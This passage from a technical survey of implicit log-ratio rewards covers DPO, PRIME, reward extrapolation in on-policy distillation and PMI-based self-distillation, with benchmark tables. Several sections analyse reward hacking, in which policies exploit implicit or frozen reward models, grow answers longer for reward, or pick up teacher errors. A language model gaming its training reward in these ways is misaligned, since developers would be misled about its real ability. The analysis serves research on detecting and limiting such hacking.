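The loss alone doesn't explain why training would end up at B. If the model could adjust each answer's score independently, gradient descent would make the chosen answer more likely. But a network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so lowering the probability of one answer can also lower the probability of similar ones. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* argues that the downward push on the rejected answer dominates because the loss is more sensitive to the rejected probability than to the chosen one, by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l), which is 100 in outcome B. However, this factor compares equal absolute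 changes in probability. For equal percentage changes, the two gradients have the same size, so the shared parameters must explain much of the outcome.

The same paper interprets DPO as an estimator of mutual information, based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

mutual information ≥ E_joint[T] − log E_independent[e^T]

Here T is any function that scores a pair of items. The first average is over real pairs and the second is over items drawn independently. Using a log ratio for T, and one chosen and one rejected answer as the sample, leads to the DPO loss after some approximations. Adding a constant to every score changes both terms of the bound equally, so the bound, like the loss, stays the same when all the log ratios fall by the same amount.

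The proposed remedy, Mutual Information Optimization (MIO), uses a different estimator that scores each ratio separately. If u is π/π_ref for the chosen answer and v is the same ratio for the rejected one, the loss is

log(1 + 1/u) + ½ log(1 + u) + ½ log(1 + v)

The first two terms are smallest at u = 2, so the loss rewards doubling the chosen answer's probability but not raising it further. The loss is 1.39 before training, 1.05 for outcome A and 1.30 for outcome B, so A now has the lower loss, though B still improves on no training. The paper's gradient analysis also uses a version that raises each ratio to the power β. At β = 0.1, B again has the lower loss in that version, at 1.29 compared with 1.33 for A. MIO therefore discourages the exploit but doesn't rule it out.

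In a toy experiment with four prompts and ten possible responses, DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses when the rejected one started out very unlikely, and MIO did not. Similarly, when the researchers trained Mistral-7B on 64,000 preference pairs, the implicit rewards of chosen responses fell under DPO and two related methods, IPO and ORPO, but rose under MIO.

It is less clear how much harm the fall does. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

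| Model | Before | DPO | IPO | MIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.3% | 36.5% | 3.7% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 54.4% | 53.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 73.5% | 71.6% | 75.4% |

On Mistral, the chosen answers became less likely under both DPO and IPO, but DPO improved accuracy while IPO nearly destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic. A fall in the probability of chosen answers is therefore a reason to check a model, but a poor measure of the damage. MIO did best in this table, though another preference method, KTO, reached 41.8% on Mistral.

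### Token rewards from outcome labels

A ratio learned in training can then score text for another policy. This is attractive for long solutions to math problems, where a single score at the end gives little information about which step went wrong. A process reward model scores each step, but training a conventional one requires a label at every step, as Lambert describes.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that labelling steps automatically, by sampling many continuations from each one, takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a model on outcomes. They avoid step labels by defining the reward for a whole solution as r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] and training π so that σ(r) is high for correct solutions and low for incorrect ones. The log ratio for a solution is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so the reward for a step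 is β times the sum over that step's tokens. They call the trained model an implicit process reward model.

Their justification is an identity for partial solutions:

β log [ π(partial) / π_ref(partial) ] = β log E[ e^(r(y)/β) ]

The average is over all the ways the reference model might complete the solution. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the left side gives the expected outcome reward at each step. But the identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, because probabilities sum to 1. It carries the model's scores for complete solutions back to earlier steps, along with any errors in them.

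The average is also exponential, so it gives extra weight to the best completions. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05. At that setting, if one in a hundred completions of a partial solution would earn 0.5 more than the rest, the exponential average raises the partial solution's value by 0.27, whereas an ordinary average would raise it by 0.005. A step can therefore score well because it leaves a small chance of success.

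The method reranked solutions to competition math problems better than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling, and it used less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding step labels didn't improve it further. However, reranking is a weak test of a reward because the policy can't adapt to the reward's mistakes.

### Frozen and updated reward models

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on these token rewards using a method called PRIME. The policy generates four solutions to each problem, and an automatic checker marks them. The implicit reward model scores every token, then trains on the same solutions and marks. The policy learns from both the token rewards and the checker's marks. The reference model in the ratio stays fixed, and there is no KL penalty on the policy.

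After 240 steps, the policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven math and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on the checker's result alone and 28.8% before either kind of training. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward.

Because the reward model needs only outcome labels, Cui and colleagues can keep updating it as the policy changes. To test whether these updates matter, they first trained a reward model on 500,000 extra solutions written by other models. They then used it in two runs, frozen in one and updated in the other, and measured how accurately it distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. The frozen model started with high accuracy but got worse over roughly 200 steps, while the updated one improved. The run with updates also had higher test scores.

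A third run did best. Its reward model started as a copy of the initial policy, with no earlier training as a reward model, so every token reward was zero at first. Cui and colleagues suggest that the reward model benefited from learning only from the policy's own solutions.

They interpret the comparison as evidence that updating reduces reward hacking. The falling accuracy shows that a frozen ratio becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the ratio's training data. But every run also used the checker's verdict, which a policy can't raise by writing wrong answers that look good to the reward model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much reward hacking a frozen ratio would cause if it were the only reward.

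Updating also fails to correct a useless habit that appears mainly in correct solutions, because the outcome labels support it. If the policy instead finds a phrase that earns high token rewards in wrong solutions, those solutions enter the next batch marked as wrong, and training lowers their ratio.

### One total, many possible steps

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that outcome training constrains only the sum of the token rewards. A correct solution in three steps could have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, or of 9, −8 and 1. Both add up to 2, so both fit the outcome label, but a policy would be rewarded for the second step in the first case and penalized for it in the other. Yuan and colleagues' identity would remove this ambiguity if the model scored every possible completion correctly. In practice the model learns from a few sampled solutions per problem,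 and Gao and colleagues argue that the remaining ambiguity lets it reward formatting and other features that accompany success without contributing to it.

Their alternative is still a log ratio. At every point in a solution, they train the cumulative ratio, divided by the number of tokens so far, to predict whether the solution will turn out correct. They tested this on ProcessBench, which measures how well a reward model finds the first error in a solution. With Qwen3-0.6B, their model had an F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) of 39.1, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary implicit model and 38.2 for Q-RM, an explicit reward model. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were much closer, with 45.6 for their model, 42.2 for the ordinary implicit model and 45.3 for Q-RM.

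On Qwen3-8B, the two implicit methods were almost tied at picking the best of several complete solutions (46.7% and 46.8%). A reward can therefore rank whole solutions well and still score individual steps unreliably, and a token-level policy gradient uses those step scores.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies, which gives a second test of PRIME. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of math problems. Every run in the last three columns used the checker's verdict.

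| Starting model | Before | Checker only | PRIME | Checker with Gao and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7% | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

PRIME scored less than one point higher than the checker alone on the Qwen models and slightly lower on the Llama models. These runs aren't an exact replication because they used a different outcome-only algorithm from the original experiment, but they make PRIME's original gain of about four points look less general.

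In another variant, Gao and colleagues reward both the tokens that the policy sampled and likely tokens that it didn't. They exclude tokens whose probability under the current policy is too low, to filter out noise in the tail of the distribution. This filter is similar to the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding.

### New wording and new subjects

An optimizer can choose its own wording, so a reward has to give sensible scores to phrasings that were not in its training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit and explicit rewards using the same starting models, data and loss. An explicit reward model adds a small layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of an answer.

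In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both types ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their analysis of training explains how a reward can end up backwards. Training raises the explicit reward for an unseen answer if its internal representation resembles that of the chosen answer. These representations tend to capture meaning, so paraphrases of the chosen answer also gain reward. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens, and raising one token's probability leaves less for the others that could fill the same place. Making one way of agreeing more likely can therefore make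 the others less likely, which lowers their reward.

The results on ordinary data were less extreme. The table shows how often each type ranked the better answer higher, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
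| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | New math examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards generalized worse than explicit rewards when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, they generalized better in one experiment and about equally well in the other, where both performed close to chance.

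The subtracted term doesn't seem to cause the gap, which remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference model and scored answers by log-probability alone. They also rejected the idea that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. On a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once, implicit models picked the valid route 99.3% of the time but never produced one. This is possible because raising an answer's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ adds 23 to its log-ratio score but leaves the answer almost impossible to sample.

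A later benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests reward models on a range of preferences. The implicit reward from an 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4%, while three explicit models of similar size from the Skywork series scored between 64.7% and 70.0%. This agrees with the chat results, but the models had different training data, so the type of reward may account for only part of the gap.

### Length

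Unlike a log-probability, a log ratio can rise as a text gets longer. If the numerator model generates the text, each new token adds, on average, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. If that average is 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer would score about 5 and a 400-token answer about 20, even if the extra 300 tokens add nothing useful. If the reference model generates the text, the average is negative and longer answers score lower.

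A policy trained on an already learned ratio moves towards text with high probability under the numerator, so it can be rewarded for writing more. Methods that sum process rewards have a related weakness. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, which is motivated by the concern that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a policy exploit steps with falsely high scores.

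PRIME partly prevents a model from increasing its total reward by writing longer solutions. Before adding up the token rewards, it subtracts from each one the average token reward in the other solutions to the same problem. If every token's reward were 0.05, the total would be zero at any length. But a model can still gain by repeating tokens with above-average rewards. Fifty extra tokens, each 0.02 above the average, would add 1.0 to the total.

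Dividing by length is the more direct correction. SimPO, a variant of DPO that Liao and colleagues describe, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token:

r(x, y) = (β / number of tokens) × log π(y | x)

Averaging removes the reward for length alone but introduces other incentives. If a 50-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, adding 50 tokens of predictable filler at −0.1 raises the average to −0.55. SimPO trains on fixed pairs, so the policy can't add filler during training, but it could if someone reused the score as a reward. An averaged log ratio handles filler better, because tokens that both models predict equally well contribute zero and pull the average toward zero. But it can favour short answers that stop after their highest-scoring part.

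The evidence for length normalization is mostly indirect. Gao and colleagues observe that cumulative ratios generally grow in size with length, so they divide by the number of tokens. They also found that scoring each step by its own tokens, instead of by the whole solution so far, located errors better for every implicit model they tried. But their method changes both the training target and the normalization, so its gains can't be credited to either one. Liao and colleagues' preference method improved performance both with and without normalization.

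### Are implicit rewards harder to hack?

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that a separate reward model can become outdated as the policy changes, whereas DPO's implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training. This is true by definition, since the policy is the numerator of the ratio that defines the reward. But the reward can match the policy without matching the annotators' preferences. In outcome B, it tracked the policy exactly while the chosen answer became less likely. The argument also stops applying once someone freezes the ratio and trains a new policy on it.

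The bound on how often high log ratios occur by chance provides a better argument. At β = 0.05, an implicit reward of 0.5 requires a log ratio of 10, which at most one in 22,000 samples from the reference model can reach. A separate reward model has no such limit and could mistakenly give its top score to a tenth of all ordinary answers. A policy trained on the implicit reward therefore has fewer overrated texts to find at first. This protection weakens during training because the policy can learn to write those rare texts every time.

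*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) provides some experimental support. It uses contrastive decoding to raise the implicit reward of two 3-billion-parameter models, subtracting the log-probabilities of the model before DPO from those of the model after it. As the subtraction weight (μ in this report) increased from 0 to 1, the implicit reward rose steadily. The score from a separate reward model was also relatively high for μ between 0.5 and 1, and much lower for smaller μ. Answer lengths hardly changed. However, the decoder had a plausibility constraint and the experiment did not train a policy on the ratio, so it left out the conditions in which hacking is most likely.

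Explicit process rewards have failed during training. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts kept giving a policy higher scores even after the policy's success rate had peaked and begun to fall. One possible explanation given in the paper is that the policy had moved too far from the reward model's training data. Cui and colleagues give the same reason for the declining accuracy of their frozen implicit model, which suggests that whether a reward model is frozen matters more than whether it is implicit. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also warn that policies may severely hack process rewards in online training, and that outcome rewards can work better.

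The practical advantage of implicit rewards is that they are easy to update. Explicit step-level models need new step labels as the policy changes, while PRIME reuses the outcome labels it already has. An explicit model that scores only whole answers could train on the same outcome labels, so this advantage applies only to step and token rewards.

Gao and colleagues' experiments come closest to directly comparing implicit and explicit rewards. Policies trained with a DPO reward averaged 14.0%, 34.3%, 4.5% and 8.8% on the four starting models, and policies trained with the explicit Q-RM averaged 13.7%, 33.4%, 4.2% and 9.2%. Neither type did clearly better, and the runs used different training algorithms for each. A cleaner test would train both types on the same data, freeze them, and optimize a policy against each without a checker, while tracking true accuracy as the reward rises.

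## Training a student past its teacher with a scaled log ratio

On-policy distillation scores each token a student model generates by how much more likely it is under the teacher than under the student. Normally, the student has nothing more to gain once it matches the teacher. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues removed this limit by scaling part of the reward. Some of the students outperformed their teachers, but stronger scaling made answers longer and could make training unstable.

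### From matching to extrapolation

Ordinary on-policy distillation is equivalent, as noted earlier, to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at β = 1. With π for the student, π_T for the teacher and π_ref for a reference model, it maximizes

E_{y∼π} [ log ( π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Any reference model gives the same objective, even one of a different size, because its log-probability cancels.

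The cancellation ends once the reward has a weight λ other than 1:

E_{y∼π} [ λ log ( π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy is then

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_T(y | x)^λ × π_ref(y | x)^(1−λ)

For λ between 0 and 1, the target is a blend of the teacher and the reference. When λ is above 1, the reference's exponent is negative, so the target lies beyond the teacher, away from the reference. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation. Its subtraction weight, as defined for decoding, is μ = 1 − 1/λ.

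The table shows the effect on a choice between two continuations. The teacher produces one of them 20% of the time, and the reference produces it 1% of the time.

| λ | μ | Target probability of that continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 86% |

The result is the same whether the continuation is a useful step that the teacher learned or a mistake that it picked up.

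Trainers usually credit each token with its own log ratio and ignore its effect on later tokens. The target is then normalized at every token, so it has the same formula as context-aware decoding with strength s = λ − 1. A student trained at λ = 1.25 learns to imitate that decoder at s = 0.25, half the strength its designers used for summaries.

### The sweep and its limits

Yang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on math or code, then distilled each copy back into the original model, which also served as the reference. They tried values of λ up to 1.5, and 1.25 worked best in math.

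| Model | Math average | Code average |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the math teacher only to 46.9%, so an undertrained teacher doesn't explain the student's lead. But the student passed its teacher only when the two were the same size. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7%, extrapolation raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3%.

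At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was hacking the implicit reward by favoring tokens with very high log ratios, including some whose ratios were too large because of bias.

If so, the peaks probably weren't at absurd tokens. In the contrastive decoding example, the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, about 37,500 times the small model's probability. If those models were the teacher and reference, the token's target probability would still be only about 6 in 10 million at λ = 1.5. With a subtraction weight of one third, the target depends mostly on the teacher's own probability, so a harmful peak would have to be at a token that the teacher already writes fairly often.

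The token that ends an answer is one such token. Responses grew steadily longer as λ increased, which Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the length bias of implicit rewards. Extrapolation also distorts length in the same way as context-aware decoding. If each model has a fixed chance of stopping at every token, and answers average 1,000 tokens for the teacher and 500 for the reference, the target's answers average about 1,190 tokens at λ = 1.25 and 2,000 at λ = 2.

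Longer answers can look worse if the evaluation cuts them off. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the method with a Qwen3-1.7B student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, then scored the same students under two length limits, including the limit of about 16,000 tokens that Yang and colleagues used. The table gives averages for two years of AIME, a mathematics competition.

| λ | Answers cut off at 16,000 tokens | Accuracy, 16,000-token limit | Accuracy, 32,000-token limit |
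|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3% | 37.3% | 39.6% |
| 1.25 | 53.1% | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| 1.5 | 62.8% | 34.6% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 32.1% | 45.4% |

Extrapolation reduced accuracy under the shorter limit and raised it under the longer one. Nearly all the cut-off answers were unfinished reasoning, and only one repeated endlessly. Some of the decline that Yang and colleagues saw at λ = 1.5 may therefore come from their length limit.

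Some failures have causes other than length limits. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) applied the same method to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and every λ above 1 hurt performance. Accuracy was 52.9% at λ = 1, 49.9% at 1.25 and 46.2% at 2. The score for correct formatting fell from 92% at λ = 0.5 to 64% at λ = 2. The paper attributes the harm to noise, because each update relies on a single sampled token. The noise from the extra reward grows with (λ − 1)², so it is 16 times as large at λ = 2 as at 1.25. This noise could destabilize training even if every log ratio were correct.

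Repeating the extrapolation is riskier still. *RISE* (2026) alternates reinforcement learning with distillation from an extrapolated version of the model itself. Without the reward for correct answers, each round amplified the previous round's change, and the model eventually wrote text that never stopped. The safe range of extrapolation also narrowed over training.

### Which model to subtract

When the teacher is a trained copy of the student, the original model is the obvious denominator. When the teacher is a larger model, the denominator could be either the student's starting model or the teacher's base model from before reinforcement learning.

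Yang and colleagues argue for using the teacher's own base model as the denominator of the ratio. This ratio isolates what reinforcement learning changed, while the ratio of a large teacher to a small student also includes every difference in their knowledge and behavior. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, switching to the teacher's base consistently improved results. The method requires access to that base model, which developers don't always release, and extra compute to run it.

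Some of the unwanted differences are matters of style. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, compared a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 8,192 of the student's math solutions. The average size of the log ratio was 1.23 at style tokens, such as answer labels and formatting, and 0.35 at mathematical tokens. But mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so their total was still roughly twice that of the style tokens. If the starting student is the reference, extrapolation amplifies this same log ratio at the start of training.

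The same researchers found that extrapolation raised a student's average from 42.9% to 47.1% with one Qwen teacher and from 43.2% to 45.0% with another. With a teacher from the unrelated MiMo family, it lowered the average from 50.7% to 44.4%.

In *D²-OPD*, Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) used extrapolation at λ = 1.25 as a baseline for three pairs of models. It beat ordinary distillation by 4.5 and 5.8 points in the two pairs where they could subtract the teacher's base. In the third pair, they had to subtract the student's starting model, and extrapolation trailed ordinary distillation by 5.1 points. The pairs also differ in size and training data, so the choice of model to subtract may not be the only cause. In their own method, subtracting the student's starting model alone (45.1%) worked slightly better than subtracting the teacher's base alone (44.3%), and a mixture of the two did best (47.2%).

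### Scaling each token separately

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, published in August, replace the fixed λ with a separate value for each token:

λ_t = 1 + γ q_t, with q_t = exp(−δ_t / 0.007) and δ_t = e^x − x − 1

Here x is log π_T − log π for the token the student wrote, and γ is a budget between 0 and 1 that the trainer adjusts for each batch. The ordinary distillation reward is unchanged, and only the extra part shrinks as the student and teacher disagree more.

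If the teacher gives a token 10% more probability than the student, the filter reduces the weight of the extra reward to about half. At 20% more, the weight falls to 8%, and at twice the probability it is almost zero. The weights still averaged between 0.75 and 0.85 because the two models agree closely on most tokens.

The filter also limits how far the student can pass its teacher. If a token is 1,000 times as likely under the teacher as under the reference, then with λ fixed at 1.25, the two parts of the reward balance when the student's probability is 5.6 times the teacher's, before normalization. With the filter and γ = 1, they balance when it is only about 25% higher. For a ratio of 10, they balance when it is 78% higher with fixed λ and 21% higher with the filter, so extreme ratios have little more influence than moderate ones when the filter is used.

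Sun, Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B with math and code teachers. The best fixed λ was 1.25 for math and 1.5 for code, and their adaptive method performed about as well without a search. It scored 47.66% in math, compared with 47.47% for the best fixed value, and 63.45% in code, compared with 63.60%. The math difference is seven answers out of 3,840, which is no larger than the gap between two of their runs that should have been equivalent. Ordinary distillation scored 46.28%, while an ablation that reduces to ordinary distillation when its extra reward is set to zero scored 46.48%.

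Removing the token weight had a much larger effect, lowering the math score to 43.4%. But γ could still rise to 1, so this version could apply a λ of up to 2 to every token. Its low score is evidence against strong uniform extrapolation, but only weak evidence about whether filtering improves on a moderate fixed λ. Sun, Ma and colleagues also point out that their weight measures agreement, so it can't detect tokens that the teacher and student both get wrong.

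### Capping the distance from the teacher

Fang, Wang and Pei limit the whole next-token distribution instead. At each position, they construct a target

target(a) ∝ π_T(a) × exp( b × d(a) )

where d is a combination of the teacher's log ratios to its own base and to the starting student. They reduce the coefficient b until the KL divergence of the target from the teacher is no more than a cap ε, usually set to 1. The target includes only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

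They prove that a fixed coefficient offers no such protection. Errors in the log ratio can give most of the target's probability to tokens the teacher almost never writes, even if the errors are tiny on average under the teacher. This requires huge errors on those few tokens, however. For tokens with a combined teacher probability of one in a million to reach about half of the target's probability, the ratio must be wrong by a factor of a million at λ = 2 and 10²⁴ at λ = 1.25.

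The cap is also fairly loose. Under the paper's bound, tokens with a combined teacher probability of one in a million could receive up to 12% of the target when ε is 1. Restricting the target to 16 tokens may do more to exclude nonsense, since it works like the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding.

The table shows average accuracy on three math benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

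| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 27.6% |
| Fixed λ = 1.25 | 32.1% |
| Fixed λ = 2 | 23.3% |
| D²-OPD | 47.2% |
| D²-OPD without the cap | 43.3% |
| D²-OPD without the cap or a softer penalty on distance | 42.7% |
| D²-OPD without extrapolation | 34.2% |

The most informative version has neither limit. Its coefficient could rise to 10,000, so its target put nearly all the probability on whichever of the 16 tokens had the highest combined log ratio. It still beat fixed extrapolation by more than ten points. This suggests that maximizing a log ratio is much less dangerous among tokens that are likely under the teacher, although none of the published ablations tests this by removing the restriction to 16 tokens.

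The evidence for the cap is weaker. Each figure comes from one training run, and in another pair of models the average rose from 43.2% to 48.5% as the researchers loosened the cap from ε = 1 to ε = 16. Students trained with the cap did write shorter answers than those trained with a fixed λ, whose answers nearly reached the limit of 31,744 tokens in two of the three pairs.

### Why training misses what a search finds

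A policy trained on its own samples is much slower than a decoder to find tokens with extreme ratios, and the size of the expected update explains why. At a given position, the expected change in the student's score for token v (its logit, the number that a softmax turns into a probability) is proportional to

π(v) × [ A(v) − Ā ]

where A(v) is the token's reward and Ā is the student's average reward at that position. The student's own probability π(v) multiplies everything else. In on-policy distillation, the reward grows without limit as π(v) approaches zero, but only logarithmically, so the product still goes to zero. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), which gives a short derivation, stresses that this affects the speed of learning and leaves the optimum unchanged.

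The factor comes from the direction of the KL divergence. On-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_T). Minimizing forward KL, KL(π_T ‖ π), changes the score in proportion to π_T(v) − π(v), as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) shows in a side-by-side derivation. If the teacher makes a choice 20% of the time and the student makes it 0.07% of the time, forward KL initially pushes the student towards that choice nearly 50 times as hard as reverse KL does.

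Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving teachers a deliberate flaw. The students' task was to score eight items and return a list of all eight. The teachers had learned from examples in which a fifth of the lists stopped one item early, and they made this error in 19–22% of their samples. Before training, the students made it in at most one sample in 808. After 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points in all four model families.

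Reverse KL protects the student from the error mainly because its expected update is small, and sampling luck plays a minor part. The researchers tested this by computing the update over the entire vocabulary, so that every token contributed at every position. The Qwen3 students still made the error in only 2 of 4,000 samples. When the researchers increased the update to match the size of forward KL's, only at the position where the error occurs, the rate rose to 20%. Tripling the update there raised the rate to 7%.

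Rare tokens can still cause problems when the student samples them. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that tokens with low student probability account for a disproportionate share of the total size of the updates, and often have large gaps between teacher and student. The expected push towards such a token is still small because the student rarely samples it.

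### Where the protection fails

Extrapolation changes the target much more than it changes this protection. If a student makes the early-stopping error 0.07% of the time and its teacher makes it 20% of the time, a λ of 1.4 raises the error's target probability from 20% to 72%. But students that almost never made the error didn't learn it within 42 steps, except in one run of the smallest model, where its error rate reached 71%.

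If the reference is the starting student, the reward for a token can be rewritten as

λ [ log π_T − log π ] + (λ − 1) [ log π − log π_ref ]

At the start of training the second part is zero, because the student and the reference are identical. Later it adds reward for any output that has become more likely since then, including errors that have begun to spread.

Li, Jiang and colleagues saw this in students that already made the error occasionally. The student in the last row never stopped early but often ran past the end of the list, a fault the teacher corrected.

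| Student | Error rate at start | Rise at λ = 1 (points) | Rise at λ = 1.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.3% | 19.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8% | 16.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0% | 17.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, running past the end | 0% | 9.0 | 94.6 |

With extrapolation, the Qwen3 student that started with fewer errors ended with more. Its reference assigned the error a lower probability, which made the log ratio larger. With ordinary reverse KL, a starting error rate of 0.11% was enough for Qwen3-1.7B to learn the error from its teacher.

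As the last student learned to stop after the eighth item, a common choice, it also became more likely to stop after the seventh, a rare one, because the same parameters control both decisions. Training with a teacher that lacked the flaw corrected the overrun equally well and produced almost no early stopping, even at λ = 1.4.

Longer training also weakens the protection. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the error at about the teacher's rate, as did all five runs that computed the update over the whole vocabulary. In a separate math experiment with a far larger training budget, the researchers identified 1,248 phrases typical of the teacher but absent from 1,024 samples taken from the student before training. After 30 steps, the student had closed a median of 97% of the gap between its use of these phrases and the teacher's. Most of the phrases combined words the student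 already knew, so they may have been easier to learn than a single very unlikely token.

These failures can be hard to notice. After ordinary distillation, the student that began with a 1.3% error rate stopped early in about a fifth of its samples, but 98.8% of its lists were valid under greedy decoding. D²-OPD deliberately gives up the protection by using forward KL, so that students can learn good tokens they rarely write. Only the cap and the restriction to 16 tokens then keep bad tokens out.

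### Rare rewards and frequent penalties

Under reverse KL, large penalties can also be far more common than large rewards. A token earns a large reward only if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the student does, and the student seldom writes such tokens. By the earlier bound on log ratios, at most two in a billion samples from the student can earn a reward of 20. There is no such limit on how often penalties occur. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it one in a billion, the student receives a penalty of about 20 half the time.

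In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) connect this asymmetry to training failures. When the student's predictions differ greatly from the teacher's, the student receives strong signals about what to stop writing but little guidance about what to write instead. The probability removed from a bad token goes mostly to other tokens the student already considered likely, which may be no better.

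Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was stable with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a teacher that reasons in a very different style, scores collapsed, updates became extremely large and response length drifted within about 100 steps. Averaging over 100 tokens at each position, instead of using only the sampled one, didn't prevent the collapse, so sampling noise alone can't explain it. But the second teacher was also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

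The extra reward in extrapolation behaves differently because its denominator is the fixed reference. If the student starts as a copy of the reference, large positive values are rare at first but become common as the student approaches the teacher.

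## Rewarding the tokens that a hidden solution makes likelier

In self-distillation with privileged context, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt, such as a solution. The student is rewarded for each token that the solution makes more likely and penalized for each token it makes less likely. This scores every token separately without needing a larger teacher. Self-distillation has improved models in science and coding, but in mathematics it has often done worse than training that checks only final answers.

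### How the reward becomes PMI

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, study the mathematical case. Their hidden context is a correct solution, taken from the model's own attempts if one succeeded, plus a note on whether the student's answer was right. The student's answer follows in the place where the model would normally write its reply. With x for the problem, y for the student's answer and c for the hidden context, the reward for a token is

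u_t = log π(y_t | x, c, earlier tokens) − log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

This is the conditional PMI between the token and the hidden context, given the problem and the answer so far. If both probabilities come from one joint distribution over answers and contexts, Bayes' theorem lets us write it the other way round:

u_t = log P(c | x, tokens up to t) − log P(c | x, earlier tokens)

A token therefore earns as much as it helps someone guess the hidden context. When we add up the rewards for a whole answer, the intermediate terms cancel:

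Σ_t u_t = log P(c | x, y) − log P(c | x) = PMI(y; c | x)

If an answer raises the probability of the hidden solution from 1% to 60%, the total reward is 4.1, however many tokens the answer has. The reward is an information-gain reward with the hidden solution as its target.

The assumption of a joint distribution requires the model's prediction without a hint to be a weighted average of its predictions under all possible hints. Shen and colleagues tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions in materials science. They told the model that the answer was A, B, C or D, and checked whether its unhinted prediction was a mixture of the four hinted ones. The match was within 0.001 on every question for Qwen3-8B and on 80% of questions for OLMo-3-7B. But a model that simply repeats the letter in the hint would also pass, because mixtures of its four predictions can produce any distribution over the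 letters. The test also covers only the final answer, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish the assumption for the middle of a long solution.

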